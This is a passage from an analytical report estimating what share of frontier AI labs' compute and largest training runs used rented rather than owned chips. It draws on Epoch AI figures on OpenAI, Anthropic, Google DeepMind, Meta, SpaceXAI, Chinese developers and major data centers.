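A also has a rough upper limit of 72%. Meta's chips, SpaceXAI's chips and the part of Google's fleet that Google keeps for itself even in the high case make up 28% of all chips sold, so A would reach 72% if customers rented every other chip in the world. If frontier runs use 3% of the world's compute, A would start to constrain F only at 3% or 97%, and neither limit is close to those values.

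### What has changed since the end of 2025

Epoch AI's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025. It left the first quarter of 2026 out of its hyperscaler series because the data were not yet final. Their age matters because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide more than 60% of capacity, and their owners may split them differently between rental and their own use.

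Several developments in 2026 probably raised A. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e. CoreWeave planned to double its power capacity to about 1.7 gigawatts. In the quarter that ended in January, Nvidia's sales to customers other than the hyperscalers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers, which would raise A if many of those other customers were neoclouds.

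According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Not all of this is rent, since Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own. Broadcom, which makes them with Google, aimed to deliver a gigawatt's worth in 2026, which would be about 600,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s.

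In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about four times as much compute by the end of 2026 as a year earlier. If they do, and the world's operating compute grows 2.6-fold, the two companies will use about 28% of it. Excluding the TPUs that Anthropic is buying lowers this to about 25%, which is a rough updated floor for A.

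## Which frontier developers rent, and which own?

Among the five AI labs with the most computing power, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mainly use in-house capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 48% of the five labs' combined compute.

### How the five largest labs compare

Epoch AI published the estimates below in September 2026. It considers each range 90% likely to contain the true figure.

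| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's own fleet, plus a little rented |
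| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's own fleet, plus a little rented |

OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.93 million of the 6.13 million H100e in the table, which is 48%. Counting the small amounts that Meta and SpaceXAI rented would bring the rented share to about 50%.

The ranges are wide, especially for DeepMind, because Google doesn't disclose how much of its compute the lab gets. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the rented share could plausibly range from just under 40% to about 55%.

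The definition of Anthropic's compute matters less. Epoch AI includes the chips that run Claude for customers of other companies' clouds, and these chips make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Leaving them out would lower the rented share by one percentage point.

The 48% covers everything the labs do with their chips, including running experiments and serving users, so it is not an estimate of F. A lab with a popular chatbot needs many chips for inference, which raises its weight in the 48% even if its training runs are no larger than other labs'. OpenAI's R&D used roughly 900,000 H100e in 2025. Alphabet's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for R&D. DeepMind may therefore have had more compute than OpenAI for developing models, even though it had less in total.

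### The evidence for each lab

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, then divides by the power that each type of server draws. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives only a 10% chance that it covers the whole facility, in which case OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e.

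A second method estimates how many chips OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion would rent at market prices. The result is 1.64 million H100e, almost the same as the estimate from electrical power. This agreement is also good evidence that OpenAI rents, since its cloud bill alone can account for nearly all the compute it appears to have. Consistent with this, Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI.

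The figure for Anthropic is based on a less reliable source, an OpenAI memo to investors that put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of that capacity. These chips deliver less computing per watt than the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of Anthropic's fleet, which lowers the estimate somewhat.

Anthropic's spending doesn't fit the memo well. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's. The two companies may also have counted their capacity or spending differently.

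Data centers provide a separate check on the 1.19 million H100e figure. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user. An Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. Those two sites would account for more than half of the total, before counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs Anthropic rented elsewhere.

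Epoch AI has to estimate DeepMind's compute from Google's total. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and DeepMind's estimated share was 46%. That share includes 57% of the half that Google kept for internal use (with a range of 40% to 81%), as well as the part of Google Cloud's half that runs Gemini. Google's spending offers some support for a high figure. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025, most of it shared AI research and development, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D. But Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and could also use a great deal of AI compute. This uncertainty affects DeepMind's weight among the five labs but not its classification, because Google owned the chips in either case.

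Meta's figure has the same weakness. The AI lab's share of Meta's 1.7 million operating H100e is estimated at about half, but could be anywhere from 33% to 80%. The evidence is mainly industry analysts' estimates, some of them offhand remarks on a podcast. Epoch AI itself calls the result "pretty rough".

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because most of it is in two data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has published chip counts for both. Colossus 1 had 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and 30,000 of the newer Blackwells. Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Blackwells, and together the two sites came to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 60,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented cloud capacity. Its documentation gives a slightly higher total than the table, 635,000 H100e, because part of Colossus 2's next phase may already have been running. SpaceX's accounts show that it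 spent too little on cloud services to change the conclusion that most of SpaceXAI's compute is at the two Colossus sites. Even the upper end of Epoch AI's range for compute outside Colossus, about 120,000 H100e, is less than a fifth of SpaceXAI's total.

### Are developers moving from renting to owning?

Between 2024 and 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, went from renting chips to relying mostly on its own. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, then built Colossus. Many people say that frontier developers increasingly own their clusters, but that doesn't describe the other labs well.

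If developers were moving towards ownership, the rented share of the five labs' compute should have fallen. Epoch AI also made estimates for the end of 2024, so we can compare the two years.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold |
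| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold |
| **OpenAI and Anthropic's share** | **41%** | **48%** | |

The two renters grew faster than the three owners, and their combined share rose by about seven percentage points, but that rise is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind in 2024 is 214,000 to 775,000 H100e, and its spending-based estimate for OpenAI that year is 506,000 H100e rather than 386,000. With the higher OpenAI figure, the renters' share in 2024 would already have been 45%. A small fall in renting is therefore possible, but the estimates show no sign of a large shift to ownership.

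#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic also appears to rent most of its compute. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute spending in the same six months was around $9 billion, almost 20 times as much, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. At the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

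Much of the future spending will go to the large cloud companies. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitments are about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. The commitments are take-or-pay, with payment due as the companies deliver the capacity.

Anthropic's total commitments have grown quickly. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* put them at at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. By November 10, purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, and adding either to the $276 billion or the $321.4 billion would double-count some commitments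 because the categories overlap.

Commitments like these give a renter some of an owner's financial risk, even though the supplier still owns the chips. If demand for Claude slowed, Anthropic would still owe the money. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this could put heavy pressure on its margins.

Anthropic has taken some steps towards infrastructure of its own. In November 2025, it pledged $50 billion for computing infrastructure in the United States, and Forlini reports that it now plans to set up its own data centers. Neither step means it will own the chips. Its $21 billion order for TPUs may also not be the outright purchase it appeared to be. Epoch AI describes a financing arrangement in which a separate company, set up for the purpose, owns the chips and repays its lenders from lease payments.

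OpenAI does not own its largest sites. Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large data centers includes eight with "OpenAI Stargate" in their names, some still under construction. Oracle owns five, the Japanese investor SoftBank owns two, and the Emirati company G42 owns one.

OpenAI has added cloud suppliers. It signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025, made a deal with Google the same year and added Amazon in February 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI has also agreed to use AMD's GPUs and a custom chip from Broadcom. Buying those chips outright would raise its in-house share, but Epoch AI assumes that neither had reached a significant scale in 2025.

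The claim about ownership probably comes largely from sites like these. OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly have campuses to themselves, some of which carry their names. That is a change from renting part of a shared cloud, but a developer can be the only user of a campus for years without owning any of its chips.

#### Meta and SpaceX

The rental deals that Meta signed in 2025 are large compared with the compute its AI lab already had. Epoch AI lists four:

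| Supplier | Reported value | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $20 billion, not officially confirmed | Unknown | $3.3 billion if spread over six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | Through 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | Six years | $1.6 billion |
| Nebius, a neocloud | $3 billion | Five years | $0.6 billion |

Together they come to between $7 billion and $8 billion a year. At the rental price that Epoch AI assumes for Meta, about $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, or around two-thirds of the compute Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2025.

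Little of this capacity was running by then. Epoch AI's median estimate is 91,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that none had come online. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 support a low figure, because only Microsoft and a second customer, almost certainly OpenAI, each provided more than 10% of its revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, roughly a third of the full rate. Meta signed another deal with CoreWeave in April 2026.

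Meta has also kept building its own data centers. Its Prometheus data center grew from about 92,000 H100e in October 2025 to 770,000 in late November 2026, an increase about as large as all four rental deals combined. Meta is renting more than before, but its total in-house capacity may have grown just as much, and it doesn't disclose how it divides its lab's work between the two.

In about two years, SpaceX has gone from renting compute to owning it and renting it out. By mid-2026 it had around 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 1 and 2, of which Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million remained for its own lab after it rented capacity to Anthropic. Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, then agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October 2026. It's unclear whether DeepMind or Google's cloud customers will use those chips.

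### Who has the largest data centers?

The largest sites matter because they are where a developer could most easily do a very large run on a single campus. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table lists the record-holders through June 2026 and their users at the time.

| Record from | Data center | H100e | Chip owner | User | Type of capacity |
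|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | Papillion | 80,000 | Google | Google DeepMind | In-house |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000, later 200,000 | xAI | xAI | In-house |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic | Rented |
| October 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | Both |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Amazon | Anthropic | Rented |
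| February 27, 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta | Meta | In-house |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic | Rented |
| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta | In-house |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic | Both |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Cursor, which makes a coding tool, became part of SpaceX in 2026, so only Anthropic's portion of the site counts as rented.

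Colossus 2 still held the record in late November 2026. Up to then, purely in-house sites had held it for almost 12 months in total, New Carlisle for 8, and sites with both in-house and rented capacity for nearly 8. Most of the in-house time came early. After June 2025, Prometheus was the only purely in-house site to hold the record, for about six weeks in total. But it was never far behind New Carlisle in the first half of 2026, and a few weeks' difference in construction time could have changed the order. The list is better evidence that rented sites can match in-house ones than that they are pulling ahead.

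By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 1.48 million H100e. OpenAI's Abilene site, owned by Oracle, was second with 1.02 million. Abilene's estimated capacity had doubled within a few days around the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), although part of the increase came from revising earlier estimates. New Carlisle followed with 820,000 H100e, and Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta each had about 770,000. Abilene and New Carlisle, the two sites that OpenAI and Anthropic rent outright, made up 38% of the top five's combined compute. Including all of Fairwater Atlanta, which Microsoft also uses, raises this to 54%.

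Ranking data centers by electrical power instead of computing capacity can change their order. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity because its Nvidia chips do more per watt than Amazon's Trainium2. The mix of owners seems likely to continue. Among the five largest sites planned for 2027 and 2028 in the same ranking, cloud companies own three that OpenAI or Anthropic will use, and Meta and SpaceXAI own the other two.

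A large data center doesn't necessarily host a large training run. Epoch AI warns that companies can divide a data center's capacity among several users or run many jobs there at once. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it. But the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000 H100s.

Single-site records also give a poor picture of Google, because it spreads its chips over many places. Papillion lost the record after three weeks and Google hasn't regained it, yet DeepMind may have had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's June list has more than a dozen operating Google sites, none with more than about 310,000 H100e. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at only 44% of the world's AI compute, and for some of the covered sites Epoch AI knows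 neither the owner nor the user.

### Chinese developers

None of the five labs is Chinese. Chinese developers both rent and own compute. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting any chips rented abroad or smuggled into China. If Chinese developers had used all of that 1 million as in-house capacity, adding it to the five labs' total would lower the rented share from 48% to 41%.

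The evidence on renting is best for Z.ai and MiniMax because their stock-market prospectuses describe how they obtain compute. MiniMax uses only cloud services for R&D, according to Denain and Wu. Z.ai owns and leases some equipment, but its disclosures suggest that it relies mainly on outside providers for training and other core R&D. Both companies are therefore renters, like OpenAI and Anthropic.

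Z.ai and MiniMax operate on a far smaller scale, however. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, MiniMax could have rented about 5,000 to 11,000 GPUs for a year with its disclosed R&D spending, and Z.ai about 8,000 to 16,000. Both are fewer than the 20,000 H100s that xAI rented from Oracle in 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax would matter in a count of companies that rent, but they barely affect a figure weighted by compute.

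Alibaba is the clearest Chinese case of in-house capacity. It owns and uses its data center at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100e in early 2026. But Alibaba also has a large cloud business, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much of the site's capacity goes to Alibaba's own model developers.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a data center at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that belongs to VNET, a Chinese data-center company. Whether the site counts as rented or in-house capacity depends on a single entry in Epoch AI's database, which records who owns the chips. Epoch AI at first listed VNET as the chip owner, which would make the chips rented. On October 30, 2026, it changed the owner to ByteDance and marked the entry as speculative. If the new entry is right, the site counts as in-house capacity, even though VNET owns the building.

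Huawei designs AI chips and owns large clusters of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the data center Huawei owns at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e. That was only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November. Huawei also runs a cloud business, and Epoch AI lists no user for Horinger. Huawei could train models on its own chips there, but it may also rent capacity at the site to customers.

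Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is best left unclassified. Like Z.ai and MiniMax, it is a young company without a large cloud business, but that similarity is not evidence of who owns the chips it trains on.

Chinese developers have a strong reason to rent abroad, because it could give them access to chips they can't import. US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

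How much of this happens is largely unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. One site in Malaysia suggests how much the public record could be missing. DayOne Nusajaya had about 280,000 H100e in early 2026, more than twice as much as Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Epoch AI's June list gives no owner or user for the Malaysian site. Its tenants could come from any country, but if one Chinese developer rented all of it, that developer would have more than 15 times as much compute as Z.ai or MiniMax could have rented with their disclosed R&D spending.

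## What share of the largest training runs used rented chips?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and developers probably trained about 20 of them (61%) on rented chips. Weighting the runs by FLOP lowers the share to about 45%, mostly because of one very large run that xAI did on its own cluster. Allowing for errors in the data and for newer models, F was probably between 30% and 70%.

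### The 33 models

To build its list, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware for runs of this size. It then searched benchmarks and leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, for lesser-known models that scored as well as those already above the compute threshold.

The list doesn't include where developers trained the models, so we classified each one as trained on rented or in-house capacity ourselves. For most models, we based this on how the developer obtained its chips at the time, not on a record of the run itself.

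The evidence is good for six developers, which made 25 of the 33 models. OpenAI mostly rents through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) describes the clusters that Microsoft built for OpenAI. The first, in Iowa, had about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, roughly the number that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. The second, in Arizona, grew to about 130,000 newer GPUs in four buildings. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI but did not control it, so these chips count as rented.

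Anthropic also rented nearly all its compute, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, relied mainly on outside providers. Google trained on its own fleet. Meta most likely did too, since its large cloud deals came after both of its models on the list. xAI used both rented chips and its own. It trained Grok-2 on chips rented from Oracle, then in September 2024 opened Colossus, a data center with 100,000 H100s that Fortune (2024) described as designed to train Grok. Grok-3 came out five months later.

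The classification of the other six developers is an assumption. Inflection and Mistral were start-ups, which usually rent. The list's only hint about Mistral is that Epoch AI estimated the size of one run from its cost and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud company. Huawei owns large clusters. Nvidia makes the chips but also rents capacity from cloud companies. The Saudi oil company Aramco could have used rented or owned chips. ByteDance is the most doubtful case, because Ontiveros and colleagues say it trains its video models in Arizona and believe it rents from all the major US hyperscalers.

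The table gives each model's estimated training compute in units of 10^25 FLOP. A dash means Epoch AI believes the model is above the threshold but has no numerical estimate.

| Developer | Models | Sum of estimates | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4), GPT-4.1 (–), o1 (–), o3 (–), Sora (–) | 14.5 | Rented | Good |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) | 28.6 | Rented | Good |
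| Z.ai | GLM-4 (1.2), GLM-4-Plus (3.6) | 4.8 | Rented | Good |
| xAI, before Colossus | Grok-2 (3.0) | 3.0 | Rented | Good |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 (1.0), Inflection-2.5 (1.0) | 2.0 | Rented | Assumption |
| Mistral | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) | 3.2 | Rented | Assumption |
| **All rented** | **20 models** | **56.1** | | |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6), Gemini 2.0 Pro (–), Gemini 2.5 Pro (–), Veo 2 (–), Veo 3 (–) | 6.6 | In-house | Good |
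| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2) | 9.0 | In-house | Good |
| xAI, after Colossus | Grok-3 (46) | 46 | In-house | Good |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | 1.8 | In-house | Assumption |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra (1.1) | 1.1 | In-house | Assumption |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro (2.5) | 2.5 | In-house | Assumption |
| Aramco | Metabrain (1.1) | 1.1 | In-house | Assumption |
| **All in-house** | **13 models** | **68.1** | | |

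If Inflection and Mistral owned the chips for all four of their models, the rented share would fall from 61% to 48%. If ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Aramco all rented their chips, the share would instead rise to 73%.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate run. Epoch AI tries not to count a new release built on an existing model, but it lists OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately and says that both are likely built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built them on GPT-4o or on a shared successor, the list counts some training more than once. Removing o1 and o3 lowers the rented share to 58%. Both Inflection models are also borderline. The company reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and its statement about Inflection-2.5 implies only 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised that figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 performed better than Inflection-2.

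Another 22 models might belong on the list. Epoch AI thinks training each of them took less than 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out that some took more. In the extreme case where all 22 qualify, the rented share could be from 36% to 76%, depending on who trained them and where. Two of the candidates are the video models Kling and Seedance. Seedance is ByteDance's, so it may well have been trained on rented chips in Arizona.

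A count of models gives most weight to companies that release often. OpenAI trained eight of the 20 models that used rented chips, and Google trained six of the 13 in-house ones. If each of the 12 developers counts once, with xAI split evenly between the two groups, the rented share is 46%.

The share of models trained on rented chips fell from three of the four released in 2023 to 11 of the 17 from 2024 and six of the 12 from the first half of 2025. The main reason is that three renters, Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai, had five models on the list between them in 2024 and none in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic kept renting, and xAI was the only developer on the list that moved to its own cluster.

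### Why a few runs dominate the FLOP-weighted share

Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate of training compute for 25 of the 33 models. Developers trained 16 of those 25 (64%) on rented chips, but these runs account for 56.1 of the 124.2 units of FLOP in the table, or 45%. The difference is mostly due to Grok-3, which used about as much FLOP as the 20 smallest of the 25 models combined. Without Grok-3, the rented share of FLOP would be 72%.

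Raising the threshold makes the result depend on even fewer runs:

| Minimum FLOP | Models with estimates | Rented share by count | Rented share by FLOP | By FLOP, without Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 64% | 45% | 72% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 69% | 45% | 75% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | 50% | 32% | 72% |
| 10^26 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 remain at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the 25% in the last row depends only on the relative sizes of those two runs.

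This concentration is normal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that since 2010, a typical year has had only about three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Growth also concentrates multi-year totals in the newest year. If the number of frontier runs stays the same and their size grows fivefold each year, the newest year accounts for 80% of all the FLOP. The list roughly follows this pattern. The seven models with estimates from the first half of 2025 make up 66% of its FLOP, so a FLOP-weighted F for 2023 to 2025 mainly reflects early 2025.

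A licensing office that wants to know how many of its applicants would be cloud customers should count runs. Someone worried mainly about the most powerful models has reason to weight runs by FLOP instead, since a simple count gives Inflection-2 as much weight as Grok-3, which used 46 times the compute.

The FLOP-weighted figure also leaves out the eight models without compute estimates, four from OpenAI and four from Google. If all eight runs were the same size, adding them would barely change the 45%. If Google's four used 10^26 FLOP each and OpenAI's four used 10^25 each, the rented share would be 36%. With the sizes reversed, it would be 57%.

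### How good are the FLOP estimates?

The in-house runs are much better documented than the rented ones. Epoch AI labels each compute estimate high-precision, low-precision or speculative. High-precision estimates cover 89% of the in-house FLOP in the table but only 9% of the rented FLOP. The in-house share is so high because xAI, Meta, Nvidia and others published enough details, such as the number of parameters and the amount of data, to estimate their compute precisely. None of the estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic is high-precision.

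When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating their compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1-405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25, which was almost twice the true amount and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

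Such errors would partly cancel out if they were independent, but the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could all be wrong in the same direction, for instance if both companies' models were trained more efficiently than those used to fit the curves. The rented share by FLOP would be 32% if every estimate for the two companies were 2.2 times too high, and 61% if every estimate were 2.2 times too low.

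GPT-4.5 shows how much one entry can matter. The list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI assumed ranges for the cluster size and training duration when it estimated OpenAI's spending, and the midpoints of those ranges imply about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, almost five times as much. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also supports a higher figure, because it says GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million. The listed figure appears to come from benchmark scores, which would tend to underestimate GPT-4.5's compute because many people found the model disappointing for its size.

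If GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the rented share of total FLOP rises from 45% to 54%. Among runs above 10^26 FLOP, the rented share rises from 25% to about 50%, and two of three runs used rented chips instead of one of two. This larger estimate for GPT-4.5 seems more likely to be right.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 may instead be too high. The table uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. At the lower end, Opus 4 would fall below California's threshold. If GPT-4.5's listed figure were also right, Grok-3 would be the only run above the threshold, and F at that threshold would be zero.

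Even the estimate of Grok-3's training compute could be far off. In its main database, Epoch AI uses "Confident", its highest rating, for figures it considers 90% likely to be within a factor of three of the truth. If Grok-3 used a third of the listed amount, the rented share by FLOP would be 60%, and if it used three times the listed amount, the share would be 26%.

### Models released since mid-2025

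Epoch AI's database may eventually make this guesswork unnecessary. It has fields called "Training cloud compute vendor" and "Training data center", according to DataHub, which hosts a copy from March 2026. It isn't clear how many models have entries in these fields, because Epoch AI's public guide covers the completeness of other fields but not these two. Even basic hardware details are often missing, with only 32% of the models in the guide having an entry for chip type and 23% for the number of chips. The assignments here don't use the vendor or data center fields.

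The next table covers newer models for which public sources identify the site, the chips or at least the developer's usual source of compute.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Where the developer trained it | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Colossus | In-house |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed site | Rented |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Perhaps 2–5 × 10^26 | Undisclosed site | In-house |
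| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Perhaps 2–5 × 10^26 | Undisclosed site | Rented |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | None | Undisclosed site, on Nvidia's Hopper and GB200 chips | Rented |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | None | Undisclosed site, on GB200 chips | Rented |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None | Abilene, Texas, at least in part | Rented |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | A Stargate site in Texas | Rented |

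The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 are rough guesses from a forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, which puts both models at 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or a bit more. The information about the chips used for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex comes from Nvidia. Those two models may not come from new frontier runs, since OpenAI could have built them on an earlier base model.

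Six of the eight models were trained on rented chips, but that 75% is not a usable estimate of F. Five of the eight training entries name a site or a chip. Those five would be a better sample if they came from several companies, but four are OpenAI's, and OpenAI has had a reason to publicise its sites. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which places GPT-5.5's training at Abilene on Oracle's cloud, is mainly an argument for building more data centers.

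*The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) disputes part of that account, saying that OpenAI used the cluster of 100,000 GB200s only for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. Nvidia says that the cluster completed several large training runs, which is compatible with either version. If the paper is right, OpenAI did the pre-training somewhere else, almost certainly on rented chips too. GPT-5.5 would still count as a rented run, but a different cloud company may have hosted its longest stage.

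Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra, its largest run so far, at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI owned none of the eight Stargate sites that Epoch AI listed in June 2026, so the run was rented whichever of them it used.

Grok 4 is the largest known in-house training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours at Colossus to train it, but warns that this figure relies largely on vague public statements by xAI.

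These two runs show how quickly a FLOP-weighted F can change among the largest runs. By the original list's figures for runs above 10^26 FLOP, the rented share was 25% in mid-2025, before Grok 4 lowered it to 14% in July. Astra raised it to 55% fourteen months later. Adding Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro would leave it between 48% and 59%, depending on which of the two was larger.

The size of Grok 4's training run is disputed. Transformer notes that some people think xAI has completed a 10^27 FLOP run, but calls the claim dubious and says other estimates are closer to 10^26. If those figures refer to Grok 4, the 55% share could be as low as 44% or as high as 67%.

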